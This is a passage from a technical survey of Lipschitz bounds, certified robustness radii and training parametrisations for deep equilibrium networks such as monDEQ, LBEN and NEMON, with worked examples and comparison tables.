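Summing over the units gives ΔᵀWΔ + ΔᵀUδ ≥ ‖Δ‖². With m = 1 − μ2(W), the first term is at most (1 − m)‖Δ‖². Hence

m‖Δ‖² ≤ ΔᵀUδ ≤ ‖Δ‖‖U‖‖δ‖,

and dividing by m‖Δ‖ bounds the change in the hidden state by ‖U‖‖δ‖/m. If D = 0, the output y = Cz has the Lipschitz bound

‖U‖‖C‖/m,

with all norms in ℓ2. A direct connection D from input to output adds ‖D‖.

A ReLU network attains the bound when W has rows (−1, 0.5) and (−0.5, −1) and U and C are the identity. Here μ2 = −1, so m = 2 and the bound is 0.5. The solution is z = (1, 0) for x = (2, 0) and z = (2, 0) for x = (4, 0), so changing the input by 2 changes the output by 1. The second unit is off in both cases. When both units are on, the feedback between them reduces the largest slope to about 0.49.

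The perturbed fixed-point theorem also applies to this matrix in the ℓ2 norm, but gives a weaker bound of 1.06. It takes the worst slope of σ separately for the feedback and the input, although both pass through the same units at once. The direct proof uses one slope for their sum. It also covers the rotation-like matrix with k = 4, where m = 1 and the bound is 1. ReLU attains this bound too, because when the second unit is off, the first outputs x₁.

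Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter (2021), in *Estimating Lipschitz constants of monotone deep equilibrium models*, introduced bounds of this kind that are simple functions of m. They describe these bounds as tight and as small relative to those for comparable ordinary deep networks. Part of that difference may come from looseness in the ordinary networks' bounds, similar to what Tsuzuku and colleagues measured.

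They also bound how much the output moves when the weights change instead of the input. The same proof shows how such a bound arises. If W becomes W′ while x stays fixed, the inputs to the units change by W′Δ + (W′ − W)z, and so

‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖W′ − W‖‖z‖/m′, with m′ = 1 − μ2(W′).

One use is to bound the effect of rounding the weights. Pabbaraju and colleagues used their version to derive PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds, which use random perturbations of the weights to limit the gap between training and test error. Their bounds do not depend on depth, whereas comparable bounds for ordinary networks grow exponentially with depth.

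In the experiments of Jafarpour and colleagues, the monDEQ for MNIST had to satisfy m ≥ 0.05, which keeps the factor 1/m in the bound at or below 20. The one for CIFAR-10 had to satisfy m ≥ 1, which keeps 1/m at or below 1. A designer can therefore set the largest allowed value of 1/m before training, but U and C must also stay small for the whole bound to be small.

As m approaches zero, the bound grows without limit. For one ReLU unit with positive feedback, the true slope is |u|/(1 − w), so it grows without limit too. In other networks, the bound diverges while the true constant stays finite. Let W have rows (0, 0) and (a, 0), with U and C equal to the identity. At a = 1.9, m is 0.05 and the bound is 20, but the true constant is about 2.33. At a = 2, the bound is infinite and the true constant is about 2.41. This network is feedforward, so the equation is well-posed for every a.

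The bound can also grow with depth, even though depth does not appear in its formula. One example is a chain of n ReLU units in which the input enters the first, each passes its value to the next with weight 1, and the output leaves the last. The true Lipschitz constant is 1 for any n. Written as one equilibrium equation, the chain has μ2(W) = cos(π/(n + 1)), so m = 1 − μ2(W) shrinks as the chain lengthens, and the bound rises from about 25 for 10 units to about 2,070 for 100.

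### Bounding W, U and C together

Rescaling the hidden units helps. Multiply the slope inequality of unit i by a positive number λᵢ before summing, as in the diagonal condition, and let m now be the largest number for which

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − 2mΛ

has no negative eigenvalue. The same steps as before, with Λ^½Δ in place of Δ, give the bound

‖Λ^½U‖‖CΛ^(−½)‖/m.

For ReLU, this is the monDEQ bound of the rescaled network. It is finite whenever the diagonal condition holds. In the two-layer feedforward example, the true Lipschitz constant is 6, the plain monDEQ bound does not exist, and the best weighted bound is 12.

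The remaining factor of two comes from multiplying separate norms. The product allows for an input change in the direction that U magnifies most, feedback in the direction that W sustains most, and a state change in the direction that C magnifies most. These directions usually differ, so no single perturbation can produce all three maximum effects.

Revay and colleagues avoid the product by treating the three matrices in one inequality. They want to show that ‖CΔ‖ ≤ γ‖δ‖ for a chosen γ. The weighted slope inequality is

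ΔᵀΛ(WΔ + Uδ − Δ) ≥ 0,

and it holds for every pair of changes that the network can produce. It is therefore enough that, for all vectors Δ and δ,

γ‖δ‖² − ‖CΔ‖²/γ ≥ 2ΔᵀΛ(WΔ + Uδ − Δ).

Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic expression in Δ and δ, whose block matrix has rows

(2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − CᵀC/γ, −ΛU) and (−UᵀΛ, γI).

The inequality holds if this matrix has no negative eigenvalue. To eliminate δ, complete the square:

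γ‖δ‖² − 2ΔᵀΛUδ = γ‖δ − UᵀΛΔ/γ‖² − ‖UᵀΛΔ‖²/γ.

The least favourable δ makes the first term on the right zero. What is left depends only on Δ, and requiring it to be positive for every nonzero Δ gives the LBEN condition: for some positive diagonal Λ,

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − (1/γ)CᵀC − (1/γ)ΛUUᵀΛ

is positive definite. Eliminating one block in this way is called taking a Schur complement. (The appendix of their October 2020 preprint has a sign error in one intermediate expression of the proof, but the result is correct.)

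The last two terms only subtract, so the LBEN condition implies the diagonal condition, which guarantees a unique solution. Conversely, if the diagonal condition holds, any U and C satisfy the LBEN condition once γ is large enough. Choosing Λ = λI with λ = ‖C‖/‖U‖ recovers the monDEQ bound ‖U‖‖C‖/m, so the joint bound with the best Λ is never worse than the monDEQ bound. Havens, Araujo and colleagues also treat monDEQ as a special case of LBEN.

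For the two-layer example, the smallest possible γ is 6, which is the true Lipschitz constant. The gain is larger for the chain. With Λ = I and γ = 1, the matrix in the condition has 1, 2, …, 2, 1 on its diagonal and −1 next to the diagonal. Its quadratic form is the sum of (Δᵢ − Δᵢ₊₁)² over neighbouring units, which is never negative, and any γ above 1 makes it strictly positive. So the joint bound is 1 at every depth. The table compares the bounds, using the best Λ in the last two columns.

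| Network | True constant | ‖U‖‖C‖/m | Weighted product | Joint bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows (−1, 0.5), (−0.5, −1), with U = C = I | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two-layer example | 6 | none | 12 | 6 |
| Chain of 10 units | 1 | 24.7 | 12.9 | 1 |
| Chain of 100 units | 1 | 2,067 | 135 | 1 |

These networks are simple enough for the joint bound to be exact. In general it is only an upper limit, because the slope inequality allows combinations of changes that no input produces. On trained MNIST networks, Revay and colleagues found slopes between 58% and 93% of the bound they prescribed.

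Finding the smallest γ for given weights is a semidefinite programme. Multiplying the block matrix by γ and writing Λ′ for γΛ gives a matrix with rows (2Λ′ − Λ′W − WᵀΛ′ − CᵀC, −Λ′U) and (−UᵀΛ′, γ²I), which is linear in the unknowns Λ′ and γ². The product ‖U‖‖C‖/m needs only two matrix norms and one eigenvalue, so it remains useful for networks too large for the programme. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) also bounds the output directly, using polynomial optimisation that works for any ℓp norm, whereas Pabbaraju and colleagues bound the state first.

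Λ has to remain diagonal, because the slope inequality can fail when it includes extra terms that compare pairs of units. Revay and colleagues adapted their condition from a method for feedforward networks by Fazlyab and colleagues (2019), who had claimed that the inequality still holds with these terms because all units share the same σ. Suppose the input to one ReLU unit rises from 0 to 1, and the input to another rises from −2 to 0. The inputs change by 1 and 2, but the outputs change by 1 and 0, so the larger input change produces the smaller output change. Sharing the same σ would rule this out if both inputs started from the same value, but here they start from different values. The extra terms can therefore produce a γ below the true Lipschitz constant, and a certified radius computed from it would be too large.

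### When the solver stops early

The bounds so far concern exact fixed points, whereas a solver stops when it is close enough. Let ẑ be the state where it stops, and let r = ẑ − F(ẑ, x) be the residual, the amount by which ẑ fails to solve the equation. Then ẑ is the exact solution of a slightly different equation, z = F(z, x) + r. Treating r as the input in the perturbed fixed-point theorem gives

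‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ ‖r‖/(1 − ℓ).

The factor that limits sensitivity to the input therefore also limits sensitivity to solver error. For one ReLU unit with w = 0.99 and c = 0.01, the solution is z = 1. At ẑ = 0.9 the layer returns 0.901, so the size of the residual is 0.001, but the error is 0.1, which equals the bound.

For a monDEQ with ℓ above 1, a variation of the argument works. Let s = σ(Wẑ + Ux + b) be the result of one more pass through the layer. Since ẑ = s + r, s is the exact fixed point of an equation whose constant term has shifted by Wr. The monDEQ proof then gives

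‖s − z‖ ≤ ‖Wr‖/m,

and the error of ẑ itself is at most ‖r‖ more. For the rotation-like matrix with k = 30, where m is 1, a residual of 0.0001 guarantees that s is within 0.003 of the solution.

Multiplying the state error by ‖C‖ in matching norms gives a limit e on the error of each score. Suppose the computed scores are within e of the exact ones for every input, and a classifier's computed margin is M. Its exact margin may be as low as M − 2e, since the top score may be too high and the runner-up too low. A perturbation of ℓ∞ size ε can reduce this by 2Lε, and solver error at the perturbed input can reduce the computed margin by another 2e. The computed prediction is therefore safe if

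M > 2Lε + 4e.

A guarantee about the exact network requires only M > 2Lε + 2e, because it involves solver error only at the original input. In the ℓ2 norm, where e bounds the norm of the whole score error vector, a guarantee about computed predictions requires M > √2·Lε + 2√2·e.

In the earlier example with a margin of 1.5 and L = 5, the exact certified radius was 0.15. An error of 0.01 in the scores reduces it to 0.146, and an error of 0.1 reduces it to 0.11. The size of the error depends on the solver's stopping rule. Revay and colleagues used a solver tolerance of 0.01 in training and tightened it to 0.0001 for evaluation. If the tolerance limits the residual and 1 − ℓ is 0.05, the state error can reach 0.2 at the training tolerance and 0.002 at the evaluation tolerance.

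The limit e has to hold for every input within the radius, including untested ones. A solver with a cap on its iterations might meet its tolerance on the original image but miss it on a perturbed one. A convergence rate that holds for all inputs, together with a limit on the initial error, gives a number of iterations that is always enough to meet the tolerance.

### Solutions with a guaranteed accuracy

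*Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (Borisevich, 2026) treats the accuracy of the solution as a goal in its own right. For a layer with an ordinary Lipschitz constant κ below 1, the paper uses the residual bound with κ in place of ℓ. It adds that the residual must include the rounding error from evaluating the layer, since otherwise the computed residual may be smaller than the true one.

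Without such conditions, a small residual is not evidence that a solution is nearby. A single ReLU unit with w = 1 and c = 0.001 has a residual of size 0.001 at every z ≥ 0, but its fixed-point equation has no solution.

For smooth activations such as tanh, Borisevich's method starts at an input whose fixed point is known and moves towards the desired input in small steps. After each step, it corrects the state with Newton's method, starting from the previous state. Each correction reduces the error to at most a quarter of its previous value, plus a small allowance for rounding and inexact linear algebra. The final state is within 2^(−b) of the true fixed point on that path, where b is the number of bits requested. At b = 20, this error is at most about 10^(−6), and the 4e term in the margin requirement is negligible unless ‖C‖ is very large.

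The guarantee requires bounds on the inverse of I − J along the whole path, where J is the layer's Jacobian, and on how quickly J changes near that path. If these bounds and the time needed to evaluate the layer grow polynomially in b and the length of the network's description, so does the total computing time. The theorem provides the schedule of steps but not the bounds, which must come from the architecture or a separate check. Borisevich checked the mathematical core in the proof assistant Lean 4.

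Those limits are unnecessary for networks that meet the conditions described earlier. A second version of the method requires no derivatives, so it allows ReLU, and it works with any solver whose steps contract by a known factor. Borisevich shows that this version covers the Perron–Frobenius condition, monDEQ and NEMON, provided that the computer can carry out each solver step to the required precision.

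This version shows that the problem is tractable in principle, but its proof uses far more steps than ordinary iteration. For the rotation-like matrix with k = 30, the paper guarantees a contraction factor of about 0.983 per step for Peaceman–Rachford splitting. If the first step has length at most 1, about 1,060 steps bring the solver's auxiliary vector within 2⁻²⁰ of its limit. The schedule in the proof needs roughly 28 million steps because it solves a long series of intermediate equations. Borisevich allows the original solver to be used directly if the network already has a valid certificate, which is the sensible choice here.

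The procedure runs within a fixed budget and returns either a certified answer or "inconclusive". An inconclusive result means only that the available checks did not succeed in time, so the equation may still have exactly one solution.

An equilibrium network can be computed accurately and still not be robust. Borisevich considers two tanh units, z₁ = tanh(z₁/2 + x) and z₂ = tanh(Kz₁ + x), with a very large weight K. Solving them in order requires only about log₂K extra bits of precision in z₁, but the slope of z₂ with respect to x is 2K + 1 at x = 0. For K = 2²⁰, the solver needs about 20 extra bits, while the Lipschitz constant exceeds two million and any certified radius based on it is tiny.

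The paper also covers networks that are not well-posed. The equation z = tanh(2z + x) has three solutions when x lies between about −0.53 and 0.53. Borisevich's method can follow one chosen solution as x varies, even through the turning points where two solutions merge, by letting x reverse direction along the curve. This gives a certified value for the chosen solution. However, the slope of z with respect to x is infinite at a turning point, so no Lipschitz bound holds across it. A certified radius for the prediction still requires a condition on W that rules out turning points.

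## Bounds in the ℓ∞ norm and why the norm matters

The monDEQ and LBEN bounds use the ℓ2 norm, but many attacks limit how much each pixel can change, which limits the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) follows common practice and tests ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST and of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1.

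If all d input values change by ε, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of ε and an ℓ2 norm of √d·ε. An MNIST image has 784 values, so √d is 28. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, about 3% of its range, therefore gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74.

### Converting an ℓ2 bound

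Any vector δ with d entries satisfies ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ √d·‖δ‖∞. If a network has the ℓ2 Lipschitz bound L₂, then

‖y′ − y‖∞ ≤ ‖y′ − y‖2 ≤ L₂‖δ‖2 ≤ √d·L₂‖δ‖∞,

so √d·L₂ is a valid ℓ∞ bound. Similarly, an ℓ2 certified radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d. In the other direction the number stays the same: an ℓ∞ radius of r is also an ℓ2 radius of r, because a perturbation shorter than r has no entry as large as r.

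Converting the certified ℓ2 radius to the ℓ∞ norm gives a larger radius than converting the Lipschitz constant. The ℓ2 radius m/(√2·L₂) becomes m/(√2·√d·L₂) in the ℓ∞ norm. Converting L₂ first and then using the ℓ∞ rule gives m/(2√d·L₂), which is smaller by a factor of √2. Jafarpour and colleagues converted the constant for monDEQ when they compared it with NEMON on CIFAR-10, so their monDEQ radii could have been about 41% larger with no new theory.

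The factor √d in the conversion from an ℓ2 to an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is partly looseness and partly real sensitivity. For a single linear score wᵀx, the ℓ2 constant is ‖w‖2 and the ℓ∞ constant is the sum of the absolute weights, since the worst perturbation moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the score. If only one weight is nonzero, the two constants are equal and the conversion overestimates the ℓ∞ constant by a factor of √d. If all weights have the same size, the ℓ∞ constant is √d times the ℓ2 constant, so the conversion is exact. For random, normally distributed weights, the ℓ∞ constant is about 0.8√d times the ℓ2 constant, so the conversion overestimates it by about 25%.

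In *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks*, Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues (2021) call ℓ2 measures overly conservative for large inputs and dense perturbations. That is true of some networks, but others are as fragile as an ℓ2 bound converted to ℓ∞ suggests.

### The NEMON bound

A bound derived in the ℓ∞ norm needs no conversion. The ℓ∞ norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. For a row (2, −3), the worst input of size 1 is (1, −1), which produces 5.

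NEMON's well-posedness condition gives each hidden unit a positive weight ηᵢ and measures the hidden state by the largest value of |zᵢ|/ηᵢ. The input and the scores keep the ordinary ℓ∞ norm, so the norms of U and C have to translate between the two scales:

‖U‖ = the largest value over hidden units i of Σⱼ |Uᵢⱼ|/ηᵢ,

‖C‖ = the largest value over classes k of Σᵢ |Cₖᵢ|ηᵢ.

By the perturbed fixed-point theorem, an input change δ moves the hidden state by at most ‖U‖‖δ‖∞/(1 − μ∞(W)₊). Here μ∞(W) is the weighted matrix measure, and the subscript + replaces a negative value by zero. Multiplying by ‖C‖ and adding the direct path from input to output gives the bound of Jafarpour and colleagues:

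‖U‖‖C‖/(1 − μ∞(W)₊) + ‖D‖.

Replacing Dx with a constant vector removes the last term. The theorem also allows other norms on the input. The same formula bounds how much any score can change under an ℓ2 perturbation if ‖U‖ is the largest Euclidean length of a row of U, after dividing each row i by ηᵢ, and ‖D‖ is the largest row length of D.

The norm weights η matter most when information flows in one direction. In the two-layer example, W has rows (0, 0) and (3, 0), U = (2, 0), and the output reads the second unit. The unweighted μ∞ is 3, which is too large for the unweighted formula to give a bound. With η = (1, t), the weighted measure is 3/t and the bound is 2t/(1 − 3/t) for t > 3. The smallest bound is 24, at t = 6, while the true Lipschitz constant is 6.

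*Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2022) gives a version that is easier to compute but can be much looser. It uses the unweighted norms of U and C and multiplies their product by the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. If the output of the two-layer example reads the first unit instead, the true constant is 2. The bound with weighted norms is 2/(1 − 3/t), which approaches 2 as t grows, but the bound with the ratio still cannot go below 24.

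### Why the formula ignores negative feedback

The truncation at zero comes from switched-off units. The slope of σ at a unit multiplies that unit's whole row value in μ∞(W), so a row value of −5 becomes 0 when the slope is zero. The one-sided Lipschitz constant must cover this case, so it cannot be negative.

NEMON's ℓ∞ bound can be looser than one converted from an ℓ2 bound. An example is the matrix W with rows (−1, 0.5) and (−0.5, −1), with U and C equal to the identity. When both ReLU units are on, the Jacobian from inputs to outputs is the inverse of I − W, which has rows (2, 0.5)/4.25 and (−0.5, 2)/4.25. Its largest absolute row sum is 2.5/4.25, or 0.588. With only one unit on, the largest slope is 0.5, so the true ℓ∞ constant is 0.588. The ℓ2 bound of 0.5 converts to an ℓ∞ bound of 0.5 × √2 = 0.707. NEMON's formula replaces μ∞ = −0.5 by zero and gives 1, and no choice of norm weights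 improves it.

The truncation also affects training. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Jafarpour and colleagues required μ∞(W) ≤ 0, so the denominator is 1 for every such network and the bound is ‖U‖‖C‖ + ‖D‖. Stronger negative feedback can make the network less sensitive, but the bound does not account for this.

A direct estimate avoids the truncation. It is a short calculation from the slope restriction, not a theorem taken from their papers. Let Δ be the change in the hidden state, and let sᵢ be the average slope of σ at unit i between the old and new inputs to that unit, so that

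Δᵢ = sᵢ(WΔ + Uδ)ᵢ.

If sᵢ is zero, then Δᵢ is zero as well. Otherwise, dividing by sᵢ and moving the diagonal term to the left gives

(1/sᵢ − Wᵢᵢ)Δᵢ = Σ WᵢⱼΔⱼ + (Uδ)ᵢ, with the sum over all j ≠ i.

Since 1/sᵢ is at least 1 and Wᵢᵢ is below 1, taking absolute values gives

(1 − Wᵢᵢ)|Δᵢ| ≤ Σ |Wᵢⱼ||Δⱼ| + |(Uδ)ᵢ|.

This also holds when Δᵢ is zero. Now choose the unit i with the largest |Δᵢ|/ηᵢ, and call that value R. Every other |Δⱼ| is at most ηⱼR. Substituting this and dividing by ηᵢ shows that (1 − μ∞(W))R is at most ‖U‖‖δ‖∞, so the output bound becomes

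‖U‖‖C‖/(1 − μ∞(W)) + ‖D‖.

For the 2 × 2 example this equals 1/1.5 = 0.667, which is tighter than the converted ℓ2 bound. It still exceeds 0.588 because it discards the signs of the off-diagonal entries. If both were +0.5, the true constant would be exactly 0.667. For the single ReLU unit with w = −100, the estimate is |u|/101, which is also exact.

The gain has the same source as in the direct ℓ2 proof for monDEQ: one slope applies to the feedback and the input together.

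### Bounding each entry separately

All these formulas reduce W to a single number, so one row can loosen the bound. If one hidden unit has a row value of zero, μ∞(W) is at least zero, and negative feedback in the other rows no longer lowers the bound.

El Ghaoui and colleagues keep the units separate. Since σ never increases a difference, the absolute changes satisfy

|Δ| ≤ |W||Δ| + |U||δ|

entry by entry. If the Perron–Frobenius eigenvalue of |W| is below 1, the inverse of I − |W| exists and equals I + |W| + |W|² + …, so it has no negative entries. Multiplying both sides by it therefore preserves the inequality:

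|Δ| ≤ (I − |W|)⁻¹|U||δ|.

The scores then satisfy |y′ − y| ≤ S|δ|, with the sensitivity matrix

S = |C|(I − |W|)⁻¹|U| + |D|.

The largest row sum of S is an ℓ∞ Lipschitz bound. For the two-layer example, S is the single number 6, which equals the true Lipschitz constant. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) uses the same inverse to bound the output of an equilibrium network that controls a physical system.

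Each entry of the matrix S limits the effect of one input value on one score, which gives more detail than a single Lipschitz constant and lets the method handle different noise levels for different pixels. El Ghaoui and colleagues display the rows of S for a three-layer digit classifier as images, which show that some classes are more sensitive than others and which pixels an attacker might target. For an attacker who can change at most k pixels, their bound on the hidden state uses the sum of the k largest entries in each row of |U| instead of the full row sum.

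The entrywise bound only requires the activation's slope to be between −1 and 1, so it also covers activations such as the absolute value. But it does not apply to the 2 × 2 example, where the eigenvalue of |W| is 1.5.

The row-by-row inequality removes this restriction for slope-restricted activations. It reads M|Δ| ≤ |U||δ|, where M is the matrix from the comparison with the diagonal condition, with 1 − Wᵢᵢ on the diagonal and −|Wᵢⱼ| elsewhere. If the weighted μ∞(W) is below 1, the inverse of M has no negative entries, so

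|y′ − y| ≤ (|C|M⁻¹|U| + |D|)|δ|.

The largest row sum of this matrix is never larger than either of the other ℓ∞ bounds where they apply. M differs from I − |W| only on the diagonal, where its entries are at least as large, so every entry of M⁻¹ is at most the corresponding entry of (I − |W|)⁻¹. The comparison with NEMON's formula uses the fact that every entry of Mη is at least 1 − μ∞(W) times the corresponding entry of η. Multiplying by M⁻¹ gives M⁻¹η ≤ η/(1 − μ∞(W)) in every entry, and bounding U and C by their norms gives the remaining factors. Computing the bound requires solving a linear system with M, but no search for the best weights.

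### Neither norm wins every time

The table compares the bounds on four small ReLU networks. U and C are the identity in all except the two-layer example. The converted column gives the best joint ℓ2 bound multiplied by √d, which is 1 for the two-layer example because it has a single input. "None" means the bound does not apply.

| Network | True ℓ∞ constant | Converted ℓ2 bound | NEMON formula | Entrywise bound | Bound with M⁻¹ |
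|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows (−1, 0.5), (−0.5, −1) | 0.588 | 0.707 | 1 | none | 0.667 |
| Two-layer example | 6 | 6 | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| Rows (0, 4), (−4, 0) | 1 | 1.41 | none | none | none |
| Rows (−10, 10.9), (0, 0.9) | 10 | at least 19.9 | 10 | none | 10 |

In the third network, the feedback between the two units cancels only if the signs of 4 and −4 are kept, and every ℓ∞ bound here discards them. The fourth network has a true ℓ2 constant of about 14.1, so converting any valid ℓ2 bound to ℓ∞ gives at least 19.9, whereas NEMON's formula gives the exact ℓ∞ constant.

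The differences grow with the size of the input. In a network with 784 inputs, no feedback, and U = C = I, each hidden unit passes on one pixel. The ℓ2 bound is 1, which converts to an ℓ∞ bound of 28, while NEMON's formula gives the true constant, 1. If U is instead an orthogonal matrix whose entries are all 1/28 or −1/28, and C is its transpose, the ℓ2 bound and its conversion are unchanged. But the absolute values in each row of U and C sum to 28, so NEMON's formula and the bound with M⁻¹ both give 784. These are 28 times larger than the converted ℓ2 bound because they do not account for cancellation between positive and negative contributions.

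Both kinds of bound are valid for a network that satisfies both well-posedness conditions, so a user can compute both and keep the larger certified radius. Which norm gives the better bound depends on the weights, and training against one bound tends to produce weights for which that bound is tight.

### Comparing two scores directly

The ℓ∞ radius m/(2L) covers the worst case, in which the winning score falls and a rival score rises, each by the maximum amount. If both scores depend on the same hidden units, they tend to move together and this worst case cannot occur.

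Suppose two hidden units can each change by at most ε when the input changes by ε. Let the scores be y₁ = 3z₁ + z₂ and y₂ = 2.8z₁ + 0.2z₂. At z = (0.5, 0.5), the scores are 2 and 1.5, so the margin is 0.5. The largest row sum of C is 4, so the usual certificate gives a radius of 0.5/(2 × 4) = 0.0625. But the difference between the scores is 0.2z₁ + 0.8z₂, which can change by at most ε. The margin therefore stays positive for every ε below 0.5, a radius eight times as large.

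In general, let Cᵢ and Cⱼ be the rows of C for the winning class i and a rival j. The difference yᵢ − yⱼ depends on Cᵢ − Cⱼ, and likewise for D. If Lᵢⱼ is a Lipschitz bound on this difference, the certified radius is the smallest value of

(yᵢ − yⱼ)/Lᵢⱼ

over all rivals j. The runner-up need not determine it, because a class with a lower score may have a larger Lᵢⱼ. Each entry of Cᵢ − Cⱼ is at most |Cᵢₖ| + |Cⱼₖ| in absolute value, so computing Lᵢⱼ with the same method as L gives at most 2L, and the new radius is never smaller.

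Using Lᵢⱼ also avoids an arbitrary feature of L. Adding the same vector to every row of C shifts all scores equally, so the prediction, the margins and the softmax probabilities don't change. This shift can make L arbitrarily large without changing any Lᵢⱼ.

Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues introduced this idea for equilibrium networks under the name relative classifier variable. They combine it with the lower and upper limits that interval methods provide for every hidden unit. They find the smallest possible lead over class j by using the lower limit of zₖ where Cᵢₖ − Cⱼₖ is positive and the upper limit where it is negative. They prove that this certifies every input that separate limits on the scores would certify. Checking 10,000 MNIST images took 11.3 seconds instead of 9.1. *Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks* credits the same construction to an earlier training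 method for feedforward networks.

### A limit on ℓ∞ certificates

Zhang and colleagues prove that a class of ℓ∞-Lipschitz networks, which they call standard Lipschitz networks, cannot give good certificates on some very simple data, and better formulas do not remove this obstacle. These networks have a finite number of layers, each of which multiplies by a matrix with ℓ∞ norm at most 1, adds a bias, and applies an activation with Lipschitz constant at most 1 to each entry separately.

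The data consist of vectors of d zeros and ones, and the label is a function that does not depend on the order of the entries, such as OR, AND or majority. Any two different inputs are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so a 1-Lipschitz classifier based on the nearest example can reach the ideal radius of 1/2 on any such dataset. But for every such non-constant function, there is a dataset on which no standard Lipschitz network achieves a certified radius above 1/(2d), which is about 0.0006 for d = 784.

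For OR, the argument uses the zero vector, with label 0, and the d vectors that have a single 1, with label 1. Multiplying the entrywise absolute values of all layers' weight matrices gives a matrix S with |y′ − y| ≤ S|δ|, and each row of S sums to at most 1. Switching on input i changes a score by at most the i-th entry of its row in S. Averaged over all d inputs, this is at most 1/d, so the difference between the two scores changes by at most 2/d on average. To classify every example with margin m, each switch must move the difference from −m to m, a change of 2m. Hence m ≤ 1/d, and the radius m/2 is at most 1/(2d).

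Earlier researchers had attributed the loss of slope across layers to activations such as ReLU. Zhang and colleagues' theorem also covers activations that keep their slope, such as the absolute value, so the limit on the weights is the more basic cause. They also show that any standard Lipschitz network approximating the largest of d inputs between 0 and 1 has a worst-case error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2d), compared with 1/2 for a network that always outputs 1/2.

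The theorem does not cover equilibrium networks, which have no finite stack of layers and whose matrices U and C can have norms above 1. The OR argument still extends to their certificates, because it uses only the inequality |y′ − y| ≤ S|δ| and the row sums of S. Both the entrywise bound and the bound with M⁻¹ provide such a matrix S. If L is its largest row sum, the same averaging gives m ≤ L/d, so the radius m/(2L) is again at most 1/(2d). NEMON's formula is never smaller than the bound with M⁻¹, so the radius it gives is also at most 1/(2d). Comparing scores directly gives the same limit on these data. The difference has to change by 2m and its average change is at most Lᵢⱼ/d, so m/Lᵢⱼ is at most 1/(2d).

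This limits the certificate, not the function an equilibrium network can compute. The larger of two inputs equals x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is an equilibrium network with W = 0, U = (−1, 1), C = 1 and D = (1, 0). Its true ℓ∞ constant is 1, but the entrywise bound adds the magnitudes of the two paths from x₁ and gives 3. Repeating this construction computes the largest of any number of inputs with a true constant of 1, while the bound keeps growing. A network can therefore be robust on the OR data even though these formulas certify almost none of that robustness.

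The averaging argument does not apply to converted ℓ2 bounds, but these bounds are still limited. The zero vector and a vector with a single 1 are also at ℓ2 distance 1, so no ℓ2 radius that holds for both can exceed 1/2. After conversion, the limit is 1/(2√d), or about 0.018 for d = 784. This is 28 times the ℓ∞ limit, although the radius for an actual network may be much smaller.

The OR data are an extreme case, because a single pixel determines the label. If two classes instead always differ by 1 in the same k pixels, a score that averages those pixels, with signs chosen so that the differences add up, changes by 1 between the classes and has an ℓ∞ constant of 1. The obstacle matters when the label depends on a few features that could appear in many places.

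Networks can avoid this limitation by including operations that compare several values at once. GroupSort networks sort the entries within groups, and ℓ∞-distance networks compute the ℓ∞ distance between the input and a learned vector. Both operations are 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, and both can return the largest entry directly. GroupSort networks with small groups need many layers. Zhang and colleagues prove that with groups of two, a network for 784 inputs needs at least 11 layers to approximate the maximum to arbitrary accuracy. Earlier experiments had used at most four.

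An equilibrium network could use sorting in place of σ. Sorting never increases an ℓ∞ distance, so the condition ‖W‖∞ < 1 still makes the layer a contraction, with the Lipschitz bound ‖U‖‖C‖/(1 − ‖W‖∞) + ‖D‖. Sorting would let the network certify a maximum, but the proofs based on μ∞, which allow strong negative feedback, would no longer apply because they need an activation that acts on each unit separately.

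## Weight formulas that keep the bound during training

A training step that lowers the loss can also break the condition on W that guarantees a unique fixed point. Winston and Kolter note that many layers start with μ2(W) < 1 but normally lose this property during training. The solver is then no longer guaranteed to find a fixed point. In several runs by Revay and colleagues, equilibrium networks without any condition on W became unstable during training, whereas LBEN never did.

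### Why projection is slow

One remedy is to project after each step, replacing the weights with the nearest ones that satisfy the condition. For the monDEQ condition μ2(W) ≤ 1 − m, this takes one eigendecomposition of (W + Wᵀ)/2, with any eigenvalue above 1 − m lowered to 1 − m. The LBEN condition is harder because the right Λ is also unknown. After a Schur complement, the condition is convex in Λ, ΛW, ΛU and C, so projecting onto it is a semidefinite programme in these variables. For the MNIST network of Revay and colleagues, which has 784 inputs, 80 hidden units and 10 outputs, the programme has 70,000 unknowns, and training would require solving a new one after every batch of images.

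A barrier term, which makes the loss grow without limit as the weights approach the edge of the allowed set, requires a similar amount of computation. According to Revay and colleagues, both methods become a major bottleneck even for networks with at most 100 hidden units.

The alternative is to write W as a function of other variables, using a formula that gives an allowed W whatever their values. For example, one can keep a number positive by writing it as eᵗ and training t, which may take any value. Similarly, a matrix written as VᵀV never has a negative eigenvalue. Ordinary gradient descent on the free variables then keeps W allowed at every step.

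### The monDEQ and LBEN formulas

Winston and Kolter use two free n × n matrices, A and B:

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ.

The matrix B − Bᵀ is skew-symmetric (transposing it reverses its sign), so it cancels in (W + Wᵀ)/2, leaving (1 − m)I − AᵀA. This has no eigenvalue above 1 − m, so μ2(W) ≤ 1 − m. The formula can also produce every matrix W that satisfies this bound. For any such W, (1 − m)I − (W + Wᵀ)/2 has no negative eigenvalue, so it equals AᵀA for some A, and setting B = W/2 makes B − Bᵀ equal to the remaining term, (W − Wᵀ)/2.

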